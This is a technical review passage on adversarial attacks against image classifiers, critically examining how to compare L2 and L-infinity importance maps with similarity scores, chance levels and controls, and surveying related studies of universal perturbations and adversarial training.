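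Wang and colleagues compared score-based maps for L2 perturbations with cost-based maps for both norms on a number of photographs. In most cases the same regions stood out. The head of a dog and the body of a horse were important in all three maps, but the maps for a potted plant all differed. The comparison consists of example pictures without a similarity score, so it gives only a rough idea of how often the removal map, which takes less computation, would mislead. Still, the removal map seems a reasonable first approximation, at least for L2.

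### When masked attacks fall short

Re-running the attack with a region excluded accounts for interactions between regions, but it requires a very accurate search. With a linear classifier and 64 equally useful regions, excluding one makes the smallest successful perturbation 0.8% larger under L2 and 1.6% larger under L-infinity. An attack whose error varies by several per cent from run to run can't detect such a difference.

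Errors of that size occur even in standard attacks on small images. Xu and colleagues ran a version of StrAttack with overlapping blocks on CIFAR-10. With the easiest target class for each image, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.169, compared with 0.178 for Carlini–Wagner, and both attacks always succeeded. StrAttack also limits the number of active blocks, while Carlini–Wagner minimises only the norm, so StrAttack's perturbations were valid solutions for Carlini–Wagner too. Carlini–Wagner's norms must therefore have been at least 5% above the minimum on average. Different masks pose problems of different difficulty, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage error under each. A constant percentage error would do little harm, because it would increase all the norms by the same factor.

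If the perturbation size measured with only the border open is too large, every region's Shapley value rises by 1/64 of the error. This makes the map flatter but keeps the regions in the same order. An error in the size measured with everything open also shifts all the values equally. Errors for the sets in between shift the values unequally, so they can change the order.

With a fixed budget and enough steps, BIM uses the whole budget under any mask, so the perturbation sizes would all be the same and the importance map would be blank. If BIM stops at its first success with steps of 1/255, the sizes are multiples of 1/255, so a size of 3/255 can't rise by 1.6%. The search over budgets from the earlier example narrows the answer to about 0.016/255, which is half a per cent of a 3.3/255 perturbation. That is just about accurate enough to detect single regions, provided that BIM finds a perturbation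 whenever one exists.

Wang and colleagues write the masked attack as minimising the perturbation's norm plus a constant c times a loss. If c is the same for every mask, the best solution may be no perturbation when only weak regions are open, because any change that reduces the loss adds more to the norm than it takes off the weighted loss. A useless set of regions then appears to need a perturbation of norm zero. Each mask therefore needs its own search for c, and only successful attacks should count.

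Restarting, as in the masking test, fixes part of this with little computation. When regions open one after another, each attack can start from the previous perturbation and keep it if it finds nothing smaller. The perturbation size then never rises along an order, so negative values can't occur. Any of these sizes may still be well above the minimum, so the first attacks in an order still need enough computation.

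### The choice of grid

Wang and colleagues write that their maps are insensitive to grid size and border width. Their supplementary examples support this more for the grid than for the border. With the same border, the same parts stood out under different grids, such as the belly of a pigeon and the wing of a jaeger. With a different border, both the perturbations and the importance maps changed, though the importance maps differed less from each other than from magnitude maps. A weak border also flattens the map, as seen in the linear case.

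The position of the grid can matter as much as its size. If a decisive detail as large as one region sits where four regions meet, each gets about a quarter of the credit. Shifting the grid by half a region horizontally and vertically gives all the credit to one region, making the peak on the map about four times as high. Both norms should therefore use the same grid, and a careful study would repeat the computation with the grid shifted.

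Overlapping windows avoid fixed boundaries. Heshmati and colleagues use them in an attack that tries to change as few windows as possible. On ImageNet, their windows are 16 pixels wide and start every two pixels, so most pixels belong to 64 windows and the attack can place the perturbation wherever it works best. To make an importance map, one could repeat the attack with a different window off limits each time. With windows 28 pixels wide that start every 14 pixels, this would take 225 attacks on a 224-by-224 image. Shapley values are harder to use with overlapping windows, because allowing changes in one window also allows them in parts of its neighbours, so the windows can't be treated as separate players.

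Such a sparse attack can leave out regions that matter as much as the ones it selects, so its selection is not an importance map. Xu and colleagues describe StrAttack's regions as minimally sufficient, meaning that changes there are enough to fool the classifier. If an attack could succeed equally well by changing either of two dogs in a photograph, it might change only one. A map of the selected regions would then leave the other dog blank, and putting the selected dog off limits would hardly increase the perturbation needed.

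## Scoring how similar two maps are, and reading the published comparison

After the masked attacks, a researcher has two importance maps of the same photograph, each a list of 64 numbers, and has to decide how alike they are. Looking at them isn't enough, since two maps can look alike merely because both follow the outlines in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after replacing the learned weights with random numbers. With some popular methods, the two maps were hard to tell apart, and both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

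### Five similarity scores

For two maps with values aᵢ and bᵢ in region i, the usual scores are:

soft IoU = sum of min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / sum of max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

cosine = sum of aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖₂ × ‖b‖₂)

Pearson correlation = the cosine after subtracting each map's average from its values

rank correlation = the Pearson correlation of the regions' ranks

top-k overlap = number of regions in the top k of both maps / k

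IoU stands for intersection over union. If every value is 0 or 1, soft IoU is the number of regions that both maps mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Wang and colleagues used it after min–max scaling, which stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The table compares a map of four regions, with values 10, 6, 2 and 0, with four altered versions of itself.

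| Altered map | Soft IoU, unscaled | Soft IoU, scaled | Cosine | Pearson | Rank | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (halved) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 16, 12, 10 (10 added) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 0.5, 0 (more peaked) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 10, 2, 0 (strongest two swapped) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0 |

Without scaling, soft IoU falls when one map has lower values overall, even if the pattern is the same. This makes it unsuitable for comparing the perturbation sizes that attacks need under the two norms, because those sizes differ by a large factor. Cosine similarity doesn't change when a map is multiplied by a positive constant, but it does change when the same amount is added to every region. Neither change affects the Pearson correlation or the scaled soft IoU. The rank correlation depends only on how the regions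 are ordered by value.

For a linear classifier, the L2 and L-infinity maps rank individual input values in the same order, but the L2 map is more peaked. Even if real networks followed this linear model exactly, soft IoU would therefore stay below 1, while rank correlation would reach 1. This makes rank correlation and top-k overlap better measures of whether the same regions matter under both norms. Soft IoU is stricter because it also depends on whether those regions matter to the same degree.

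Different scores can also give different results on real maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared saliency maps before and after randomising a network's final layer, and found them more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

Top-k overlap leaves out all regions ranked below the top k, and its value depends on k. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adds a stricter version, rank agreement, which counts a region only if it has the same position in both rankings. In the last row of the table, the top-2 overlap is 1, but the rank agreement for the top two is 0.

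On fine maps, top-k overlap can drop sharply after a harmless change. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly moved every pixel of ImageNet photographs up or down by 8 brightness steps. The classifier's answers stayed the same, but on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. A grid of 64 regions averages over these small shifts, so its top-k overlap should be more stable.

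None of the five scores accounts for distance, so each falls as much when a map's peak moves to the neighbouring region as when it moves to the opposite corner. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a measure that does account for distance, the earth mover's distance. It treats each map as piles of earth and computes the least work needed to turn one map into the other. This would help when a decisive detail sits on the line between two regions and the two maps place it on different sides.

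Bylinskii and colleagues studied predictions of where people look in photographs, using eye movements from 39 viewers on 300 images. One of their eight scores, SIM, is a close relative of soft IoU. It scales each map to a sum of 1 and adds up the minima, and for maps scaled this way

soft IoU = SIM / (2 − SIM)

In one test, setting half of a perfect prediction's above-average pixels to zero lowered SIM from 1 to 0.59, but lowered the Pearson correlation only to 0.70. Scores based on minima, such as SIM, therefore drop quickly when one map has gaps where the other has none.

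The choice of score can reverse a ranking. One viewer's eye movements predicted the other viewers' better than a plain blob in the middle of the image did when scored by Pearson correlation (0.53 to 0.38), but worse when scored by SIM (0.38 to 0.45).

### What unrelated maps would score

A Pearson or rank correlation of zero means no relationship. Adebayo and colleagues checked this for rank correlation by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and the average correlation was within 0.001 of zero. Soft IoU has no fixed value that means this, because once scaling has removed all negative values, even unrelated maps always overlap somewhat.

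Suppose the values in both maps are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smaller of two such values is 1/3 on average and the larger is 2/3, so the chance level is 0.5. With 64 independent regions, about 95% of unrelated pairs would score between 0.42 and 0.58. If the values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the smaller is 0.467 on average and the larger 0.533, and the chance level rises to 0.875. For values spread evenly between a low end l and a high end h, the formula is

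chance level = (2l + h) / (l + 2h)

The reason is easier to see in another form of the score. If m is the average value across both maps, and d is the average absolute difference between them within a region, then

soft IoU = (2m − d) / (2m + d)

The score therefore depends on how large the differences are relative to the values themselves. High values everywhere make any two maps look similar.

Min–max scaling rules out maps that lie entirely between 0.4 and 0.6, because every scaled map contains a 0 and a 1. But it doesn't determine the values in between, and the chance level for 64 regions still varies a lot:

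| Values in each unrelated map, after scaling | Chance level of soft IoU |
|---|---|
| Mostly low with a few peaks (exponential distribution) | about 0.33 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Mostly near the middle (Gaussian distribution) | about 0.60 |
| One region at 0, the others evenly spread from 0.5 to 1 | about 0.78 |

The last row shows the effect a failed search can have. If one region gets a strongly negative value because an attack missed the minimum, that region becomes the 0 of the scale and all the other regions move up. One such error in each map, in different places, can raise the score of two unrelated maps from 0.50 to 0.78. The importance maps that Wang and colleagues published contain negative regions, but it is unclear how often they are extreme enough to matter.

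Real maps also share a pattern that is unrelated to the choice of norm. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so maps of different photographs are often high there. Bylinskii and colleagues measured this with a permutation control, which uses the eye movements from one randomly chosen image to predict those for another. Its Pearson correlation was 0.20, compared with 0 for a uniform map. On SIM, the control scored 0.34 and the uniform map 0.33, so the shared pattern barely raised the SIM score.

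For importance maps the effect could be much larger. Suppose every map has values between 0.6 and 1 in its 16 central regions and between 0 and 0.4 in its 48 outer regions, drawn uniformly and independently within those ranges. Two such maps have a soft IoU of 0.68, a Pearson correlation of 0.84 and a rank correlation of 0.56. All three scores look like substantial agreement, although the maps have only their higher central values in common. Using a correlation instead of soft IoU therefore doesn't remove the problem.

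### Stretching a flat map

Min–max scaling works badly on L-infinity magnitude maps because they are almost flat, and the scaling stretches their small differences to fill the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the L2 magnitudes of four regions are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The table compares this L2 map with two L-infinity maps whose regions differ by at most 2%, first after dividing each map by its highest value and then after min–max scaling.

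| L-infinity magnitudes | Soft IoU, divided by highest value | Soft IoU, min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both L-infinity maps look uniform. Dividing by the highest value gives them the same score, but after min–max scaling one appears moderately similar to the L2 map and the other almost entirely different. The 1% or 2% differences that cause this gap could come from a few sign steps that cancelled out.

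Very bright or dark areas cause a different distortion. If half the values in one region are already white and can't move in the direction that helps the attack, that region's magnitude is about 71% of the others'. After scaling, it becomes 0 and every other region lies close to 1. The soft IoU between a map of ones and any other map is the other map's average value, so the score would depend on how high the L2 magnitudes are on average and hardly at all on where they are high.

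This affects importance maps less if they have real peaks. A weak border makes Shapley values nearly equal, and scaling removes the large amount that all regions share, so two maps can't get a high score just for being flat. But if the remaining differences are mostly noise from the search, scaling magnifies that noise too.

### The 2021 comparison

Wang and colleagues presented their comparison at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2021. They took three networks already trained to recognise objects on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and trained them further on each of four image collections: CelebA (celebrity faces), CUB200-2011 (bird species), Pascal VOC (everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). They cropped all the images to the box around the object.

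All attacks had a fixed target. On Pascal VOC the target was "bird", on CUB200-2011 it was the common yellowthroat (a songbird), and on Stanford Dogs it was the African hunting dog. On CelebA the attacks aimed to reverse the network's prediction for one of five attributes, such as whether a person is wearing glasses. The L2 perturbations came from the Carlini–Wagner attack and the L-infinity ones from BIM. The importance maps were computed with the regional Shapley method.

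The published comparison gives the soft IoU between the two importance maps and between the two magnitude maps for each network and collection. Each entry is the average over ten images, followed by the standard deviation.

| Network and collection | Importance maps | Magnitude maps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CelebA | 0.749 ± 0.027 | 0.668 ± 0.154 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, CUB200-2011 | 0.729 ± 0.032 | 0.526 ± 0.051 | 0.20 |
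| AlexNet, Pascal VOC | 0.743 ± 0.046 | 0.577 ± 0.069 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, Stanford Dogs | 0.739 ± 0.024 | 0.567 ± 0.061 | 0.17 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 0.718 ± 0.038 | 0.534 ± 0.064 | 0.18 |
| VGG-16, CUB200-2011 | 0.681 ± 0.057 | 0.543 ± 0.070 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, Pascal VOC | 0.685 ± 0.073 | 0.474 ± 0.096 | 0.21 |
| VGG-16, Stanford Dogs | 0.742 ± 0.045 | 0.488 ± 0.138 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.762 ± 0.087 | 0.497 ± 0.190 | 0.27 |
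| ResNet-18, CUB200-2011 | 0.713 ± 0.044 | 0.552 ± 0.064 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, Pascal VOC | 0.718 ± 0.072 | 0.540 ± 0.158 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, Stanford Dogs | 0.707 ± 0.060 | 0.550 ± 0.110 | 0.16 |

The importance maps score between 0.68 and 0.76, averaging 0.72. The magnitude maps score between 0.47 and 0.67, averaging 0.54. By the formula with m and d, two maps that score 0.72 typically differ within a region by about a third of the average value, and two that score 0.54 typically differ by about 60% of that average.

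### How far the numbers can be trusted

The importance maps are ahead in all twelve rows. If each row were a fair coin toss, that would happen once in 4,096 tries. The rows aren't fully independent, since the three networks were all first trained on ImageNet and may have received the same photographs. Still, the result held for networks of quite different design and for subjects as different as faces and furniture.

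Ten images per row is a small sample, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the gaps. If we treat the two averages in a row as independent, the gap between them is more than three times its standard error in eleven rows, and 1.6 times in the other, AlexNet on CelebA. A more serious problem is that ten photographs may not represent a collection, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

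The example pictures are consistent with the scores. In most of them, the same parts of the object are bright in both importance maps, while the perturbations look quite different. This makes it less likely that the scores are only a result of the scaling. Pictures can still mislead, as the edge detector showed, and people mostly notice the bright peaks.

The table gives no chance level, so the 0.72 is hard to interpret. It is well above the 0.50 for evenly spread values, somewhat above the 0.60 for Gaussian ones, and only slightly above the 0.68 for unrelated maps that both favour the centre. That last comparison is especially relevant because each image is cropped to its object, which leaves mostly background in the corners. CelebA, where nearly every image has a face in the same place, has the highest average importance score of the four collections, at 0.74. A shared preference for the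 centre would produce this result, although the lowest average, for CUB200-2011, is only about 0.03 lower.

The magnitude scores, which Wang and colleagues present as a contrast to the importance scores, can't serve as a chance level for them because the two kinds of map can have different chance levels. Shapley values tend to be more even than L2 magnitudes. If the importance values were roughly Gaussian and the magnitudes roughly exponential, unrelated importance maps would score about 0.60 and unrelated magnitude maps about 0.33. That difference of 0.27 is as large as the largest gap in the table, and it would arise without any agreement about location.

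A difference in the maps' averages can also limit the score by itself, because soft IoU can't exceed the lower average divided by the higher one. If a peaked L2 magnitude map averages 0.3 after scaling and the L-infinity map averages 0.6, the score can't rise above 0.5, even if every region ranks the same in both maps.

Wang and colleagues give the scaling formula for importance maps and presumably applied it to magnitudes too. If so, tiny variations in the flat L-infinity maps could have strongly influenced the scores. The magnitude scores do vary more from image to image than the importance scores in every row. On ResNet-18 with CelebA, their standard deviation is 0.19, as we would expect if chance differences in nearly flat maps decided many of the scores. If the magnitudes were left unscaled, the score would depend on the perturbations' sizes instead. An L-infinity perturbation with exactly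 the L2 perturbation's regional pattern but twice its strength would score 0.5. Either way, the 0.54 is a poor measure of how different the two patterns are, although the linear model and direct measurements of concentration both show that they differ.

The reversed sign in the formula that Wang and colleagues print could matter too, because reversing both maps changes their soft IoU. Suppose each map marks 8 of the 64 regions as important and they share none. With important regions at 1 and the others at 0, the score is 0. With the signs reversed, 48 regions are at 1 in both maps and the score is 48/64, or 0.75. The figures suggest that the computation gave important regions the high values, but a reader can't confirm this from the scores.

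Wang and colleagues don't report BIM's budget or step size, or how they made it search for the smallest norm, so the L-infinity norms it found may be well above the minimum. If the excess varies from mask to mask, it adds noise to the L-infinity importance map. That noise would normally make the map less like the L2 one, so a better search might raise the similarity score of 0.72. Sampling errors can instead make the two maps more alike if both norms use the same random sets of regions. In the magnitude comparison, some of the difference in shape may come from the attack algorithms, because the L2 attack uses a penalty method and BIM takes sign steps.

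Wang and colleagues defend their grid and border settings by noting that importance maps made with different settings still resemble one another more than they resemble magnitude maps. Their evidence is visual, and the test is easy to pass because importance and magnitude can differ greatly under L-infinity. The soft IoU between maps made with two border widths would have been more informative. If changing the border under one norm also lowered the score to 0.72, changing the norm would matter no more than changing an arbitrary setting.

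The comparison makes it likely that the two attacks depend on broadly similar regions. The linear model predicts this, and the pictures are consistent with it. But the scores don't establish how strong the similarity is, or how much of it would remain after accounting for the centre of the image.

### The missing controls

Existing maps could settle most of these doubts. The most useful control compares one photograph's L2 importance map with a different photograph's L-infinity importance map, using the same network and collection. Ten photographs give ten matched pairs and ninety mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs have the same distribution of values, preference for the centre and scaling, so their average score is the chance level that the table lacks. If matched pairs also average 0.72, a mismatched average of 0.50 would mean the agreement is specific to the photograph, while 0.70 would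 mean nearly all of it comes from the way the images are framed.

Comparing mismatched pairs doesn't test whether the agreement depends on the classifier. Any two maps of the same photograph might agree because both follow the object's outline. One could test this by comparing the L2 map from AlexNet with the L-infinity map from VGG-16 for the same photograph and target. If they score as high as L2 and L-infinity maps from a single network, the maps reflect what is in the picture more than what a particular network has learned.

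A network with random weights would be a less reliable baseline. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised the upper layers of a network and found that much of the saliency map survived. Plain surfaces such as a lake or a lawn remained unimportant in the map because the unchanged lower layers hardly responded to them. A high score against such a network would therefore not prove that the importance map ignores what the classifier has learned.

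A ceiling is as necessary as a floor. Binder and colleagues also proved that, for a common image-similarity score, maps of pure noise obtain some of the lowest scores possible, and that normalising the maps doesn't change this. A low score between norms may therefore mean only that one of the maps is noisy. To find out, a researcher would compute each importance map twice under the same norm, with new random orders and new starting points for the attack. For correlations, and with independent noise, the highest value to expect between norms is

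ceiling = √(correlation between L2 reruns × correlation between L-infinity reruns)

If the L2 reruns correlate at 0.9 and the L-infinity reruns at 0.6, noise limits the correlation between the norms to 0.73, so a correlation of 0.70 would be close to the maximum. Reruns with a second algorithm for each norm, such as FMN, would also show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack.

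With both limits in hand, the score can be placed between them. Bylinskii and colleagues express a loss of similarity as a share of the distance between chance and the best attainable score, and the same idea works for agreement:

share of attainable agreement = (score − mismatched score) / (rerun score − mismatched score)

If mismatched pairs score 0.50 and reruns score 0.80, a soft IoU of 0.72 is 73% of the way from the mismatched-pair score to the rerun score. If mismatched pairs score 0.68 and reruns score 0.95, it is only 15% of the way. The published figures are compatible with both cases.

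Rank correlation should accompany soft IoU, because it depends only on the order of the values and stretching them doesn't change it. For 64 independent regions, the rank correlation between unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.13. A value of 0.2 for one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the maps are related, but an average of 0.2 over a hundred photographs would be clear evidence. Neighbouring regions tend to resemble each other, which makes the true standard deviation larger. The scores for the mismatched pairs would show how much larger.

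Rank correlation gives too much weight to the order of the 40 least important regions, and that order may be mostly noise. Top-8 overlap avoids this problem by counting only how many of the eight most important regions two maps share. Two unrelated maps without a shared preference for the centre would share one on average. If the L2 and L-infinity maps of the same photograph share six while maps of different photographs share three, an attacker who switches norms still relies on largely the same parts of that image.

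## How far the result extends

Wang and colleagues compared the two norms on three convolutional networks with ordinary training and computed a separate perturbation for every photograph. Most evidence from other settings comes from studies with other aims. A direct test of whether the same regions matter under both norms requires attacking the same classifier and image under each norm and measuring how much harder each attack becomes when it cannot alter a given region. Studies that do only part of this can still show where perturbations take effect.

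### One perturbation for all images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on a large share of all images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed such patterns for a chosen target class t by solving

minimise the average loss for t over many images x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attacks targeted a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi. The perturbation limit ε was 6 under L2 and 8/255 under L-infinity. When magnified, the perturbations show recognisable parts of the target class, such as a dog's head or a car's outline.

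To find out which pieces fool the network, Park and colleagues cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels, each about an eighth of a 224-by-224 image, from random places in a perturbation. They tested each patch without the rest of the perturbation and counted how often the network chose the target class. Under both norms, the most successful patches were the ones that looked most like the target.

The L-infinity patches all had similar norms, but some fooled the network far more often than others. Under L2 the patches varied widely in norm, so Park and colleagues scaled them all up to match the strongest one. This rules out the possibility that the network reacts only to the strongest patches. However, a patch with half the norm of the strongest gets doubled, so its score measures the pattern's effect at the higher strength, which may be more than it contributes to the actual perturbation.

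The experiment supports the distinction between magnitude and effect, but it doesn't test whether the same regions matter to both kinds of perturbation. Testing a patch alone shows whether it is sufficient, but not how much weaker the attack would be without it. In the earlier example with two eyes, either eye might be enough on its own, so the attacker could leave one out.

A more basic difficulty is that the patches are regions of the perturbation, not of a photograph, so the same bird's-head pattern can fall on a face in one image and on the sky in another. Park and colleagues also shifted whole perturbations horizontally and vertically. The success rate of a perturbation made for a single image fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, after shifts of more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect after shifts of various sizes. If a pattern works almost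 regardless of what lies beneath it, it makes little sense to ask which image regions it depends on.

Universal perturbations also seem to exploit different patterns from single-image ones. Park and colleagues added L2 perturbations to training images, relabelled each image with the perturbation's target class, and trained new networks on the result, so only the perturbation was useful for predicting the label. On unaltered test images, a network trained with single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for one trained with universal perturbations. Accuracy fell to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on just 16 images, although the patterns didn't begin to clearly resemble the target class until around 64 images. Even a perfect match between universal L2 and L-infinity perturbations would therefore be little evidence about attacks on single photographs.

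### A correlation of 0.97 between the norms

The highest published number for agreement between the norms comes from *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025), a neuroscience paper in which McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked models that predict how a person's brain responds to a picture. Each model passes the picture through an existing vision network, then uses a linear formula to turn the network's internal activity into predicted responses. Each response is for one voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a scan. The data came from four people and three brain areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and places.

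The models don't choose between classes, so there is no answer to flip. The attack instead tries to change the predicted response as much as possible within a fixed budget:

sensitivity of a voxel = largest |response to x + δ − response to x|, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The budgets were 5 under L2 and 3/255 under L-infinity. Across all models, people and brain areas, the voxels' sensitivities under the two norms correlated at 0.97. The 14 vision networks included several transformers, so the finding isn't limited to convolutional networks.

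Each point in this correlation is one voxel in one model, and the calculation doesn't use image locations. If every L2 attack changed the left half of the image and every L-infinity attack changed the right half, the correlation could still be 0.97, as long as the voxels that were easy to disturb under one norm were also easy to disturb under the other.

The linear case shows why a high value is to be expected. If w holds the weights that connect the pixel values to a voxel's response, then

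L2 sensitivity = ε‖w‖₂

L-infinity sensitivity = ε‖w‖₁

Doubling all the weights doubles both sensitivities, so the two sensitivities will have a correlation close to 1 across voxels and models that differ mainly in the overall size of their weights. Shuffling the weights among the pixels moves the important regions but changes neither sensitivity.

Pooling may raise the correlation further. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that ordinary models are far more sensitive than adversarially trained ones, and this gap can produce a high correlation even if the two norms rank the models within each group differently. The exact ranking of the models differed slightly between the norms. McNeal and Ratan Murty also warn against comparing sensitivities across brain areas, because the measure has no upper limit, yet the 0.97 correlation combines all three areas.

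The result is about which models and voxels are fragile. This set-up could also test whether the same image regions matter to both norms, by barring the attack from one region at a time and comparing how much sensitivity falls under each norm. This might be easier than with classifiers, because a fixed-budget attack always returns a sensitivity, while a search for a minimal perturbation can fail when it may change only a few pixels.

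### Steering the change toward important places

The attack by Shirian and Vadaei, which rewards change where the gradient is steep, is a more direct test of whether location matters. It works under three limits at once:

- The average absolute change over all pixel values is at most 4/255.
- The change at each location is at most a cap, which varies randomly around 12/255 with a standard deviation of 2/255.
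- Every pixel value stays between black and white.

The caps don't depend on the gradient, so important locations get no extra allowance. The guidance enters through a reward that the attack adds to its usual objective:

reward = sum of (Mᵢ − 1) × |δᵢ| / (number of values × 4/255)

M is the importance map, computed once from the gradient on the unaltered image and scaled to an average of 1. Change is rewarded where importance is above average and penalized elsewhere.

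The ten classifiers in the comparison were all robust models, and four were transformers. The guided attack beat the best of three standard attacks on all ten. The average success rate rose from 13.4% to 20.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.6% to 44.5% on ImageNet. The gains were smaller for transformers on all three image datasets. On ImageNet, for example, they were 7.8 and 9.9 percentage points for the two transformers and 15.9 and 17.7 for the two convolutional networks. With so few models, the difference may not be due to architecture.

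Shirian and Vadaei replaced the map with other maps to separate the original map's effect from the effect of spreading the change unevenly. The table gives success rates on one classifier per dataset, which for ImageNet is a transformer.

| Map guiding the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Importance reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
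| True importance | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map gives between 31% and 43% of the full gain. On CIFAR-10, even directing the change away from the important locations helps. The rest of the gain, between 5 and 10 percentage points, depends on the right locations.

The limits themselves may explain why even a random map helps. With an average of 4/255 and caps around 12/255, an attack can change a third of the values up to their caps and leave the others alone. For a linear classifier without pixel limits and with equal caps, the best attack does this to the third with the largest weights, which puts 30% of the total change in the top tenth. The standard attacks put about 11% there, so they probably used this kind of budget badly, and almost any push toward concentration may have helped. An attack designed for the L1 norm, adapted to the same limits, did much better than the guided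 attack on all three classifiers where Shirian and Vadaei ran both. On the ImageNet transformer, it succeeded on 69% of images, compared with 36% for the guided attack.

More concentration isn't always better. On CIFAR-10, increasing the reward's weight from 0.35 to 1 raised the share of change in the top tenth from 28.2% to 30.2% but lowered the success rate from 20.6% to 14.7%.

The first limit is an L1 limit and the caps resemble an L-infinity limit, so together they match neither L2 nor L-infinity. The combination forces the attacker to choose where to concentrate the perturbation. A pure L-infinity attacker never faces this choice. A pure L2 attacker does, but in the linear case the minimal perturbation is already distributed in the best way. The experiment therefore shows that gradients identify useful locations to perturb when attacking robust classifiers, including transformers, but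 not whether L2 and L-infinity attacks depend on the same locations.

Researchers could test whether the two attacks share important regions by swapping their importance maps. They would restrict an L2 attack to the 16 regions ranked highest in the L-infinity map and measure how large a perturbation it needs. They would then repeat the measurement with the top 16 regions of the L2 map and with 16 random regions. If the L-infinity map works nearly as well as the L2 map, the two attacks can rely on the same regions.

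### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training changes where perturbations act, at least under L2. Wang and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes, each with and without adversarial training against L-infinity attacks, then attacked all of them under L2. They divided each perturbation into components (groups of strongly interacting pixels) and counted a component as foreground if most of its pixels lay on the object.

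| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 63.8% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| Birds, adversarial training | 80.8% | 78.6% | 84.9% |
| Pascal VOC, ordinary training | 55.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| Pascal VOC, adversarial training | 90.4% | 85.7% | 89.2% |

The share of foreground components rises in all six comparisons, by 10 to 35 percentage points. The absolute levels are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues cropped the images to the object, so a perturbation placed without regard to the object would also fall mostly on it. The majority rule also treats a component with 51% of its pixels on the object the same as one entirely within it, and gives components equal weight regardless of how much they affect the score.

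The share of components that did more to lower the original class's score than to raise the target's also rose in every comparison, for example from 34.9% to 55.3% for ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC. This fits the move to the foreground, because an attack that mainly lowers the score for "dog" probably has to change the dog, while one that mainly raises the score for "bird" might be able to change any part of the image.

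All of these perturbations came from an L2 attack, so the table can't show whether L-infinity perturbations also move to the foreground. It also covers only finished perturbations, and an attacker barred from the foreground might still succeed with a background perturbation that is almost as small.

### Why L-infinity training makes gradients sparse

Theory offers some help with the missing half. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, start from what adversarial training minimises, which is the loss after the worst perturbation within the budget. For a small budget, the reasoning for linear classifiers applies, with g, the gradient of the loss, in place of the weights:

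worst loss under L-infinity ≈ ordinary loss + ε‖g‖₁

By the same reasoning, the extra term under L2 is ε‖g‖₂. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, so L2 training penalises them equally. Their absolute values sum to 5 and 7 respectively, so L-infinity training favours the first, which has only one nonzero component.

Gong and colleagues tested the prediction on a ten-class part of ImageNet. Ordinary training gave gradient maps with a Gini index of 0.47. Training against L-infinity perturbations raised the index to 0.57 with a budget of 0.01 and to 0.66 with a budget of 0.10. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89% to 79% at the larger budget.

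The approximation describes the effect of a tiny perturbation on one image. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result about the classifier that training finally selects. They study two-layer networks and let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the attack budget shrinks at a suitable rate. Several classifiers may then share the lowest possible error rate. Lunk and colleagues prove that the trained networks approach one of these classifiers, and that it has the smallest value of

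average of ‖gradient‖₁ over the data + α × complexity of the classifier

Here α is a constant that depends on the training settings. For L2 attacks, ‖gradient‖₂ takes the place of ‖gradient‖₁.

Their two-dimensional example shows this selection. Inside a central square, each point's label is a coin toss, so the data don't determine where the boundary between the classes should be. Ordinary training produces a very winding boundary there. L-infinity training produces one that is largely parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry. L2 training produces a roughly diagonal boundary, so the gradient has two entries of similar size.

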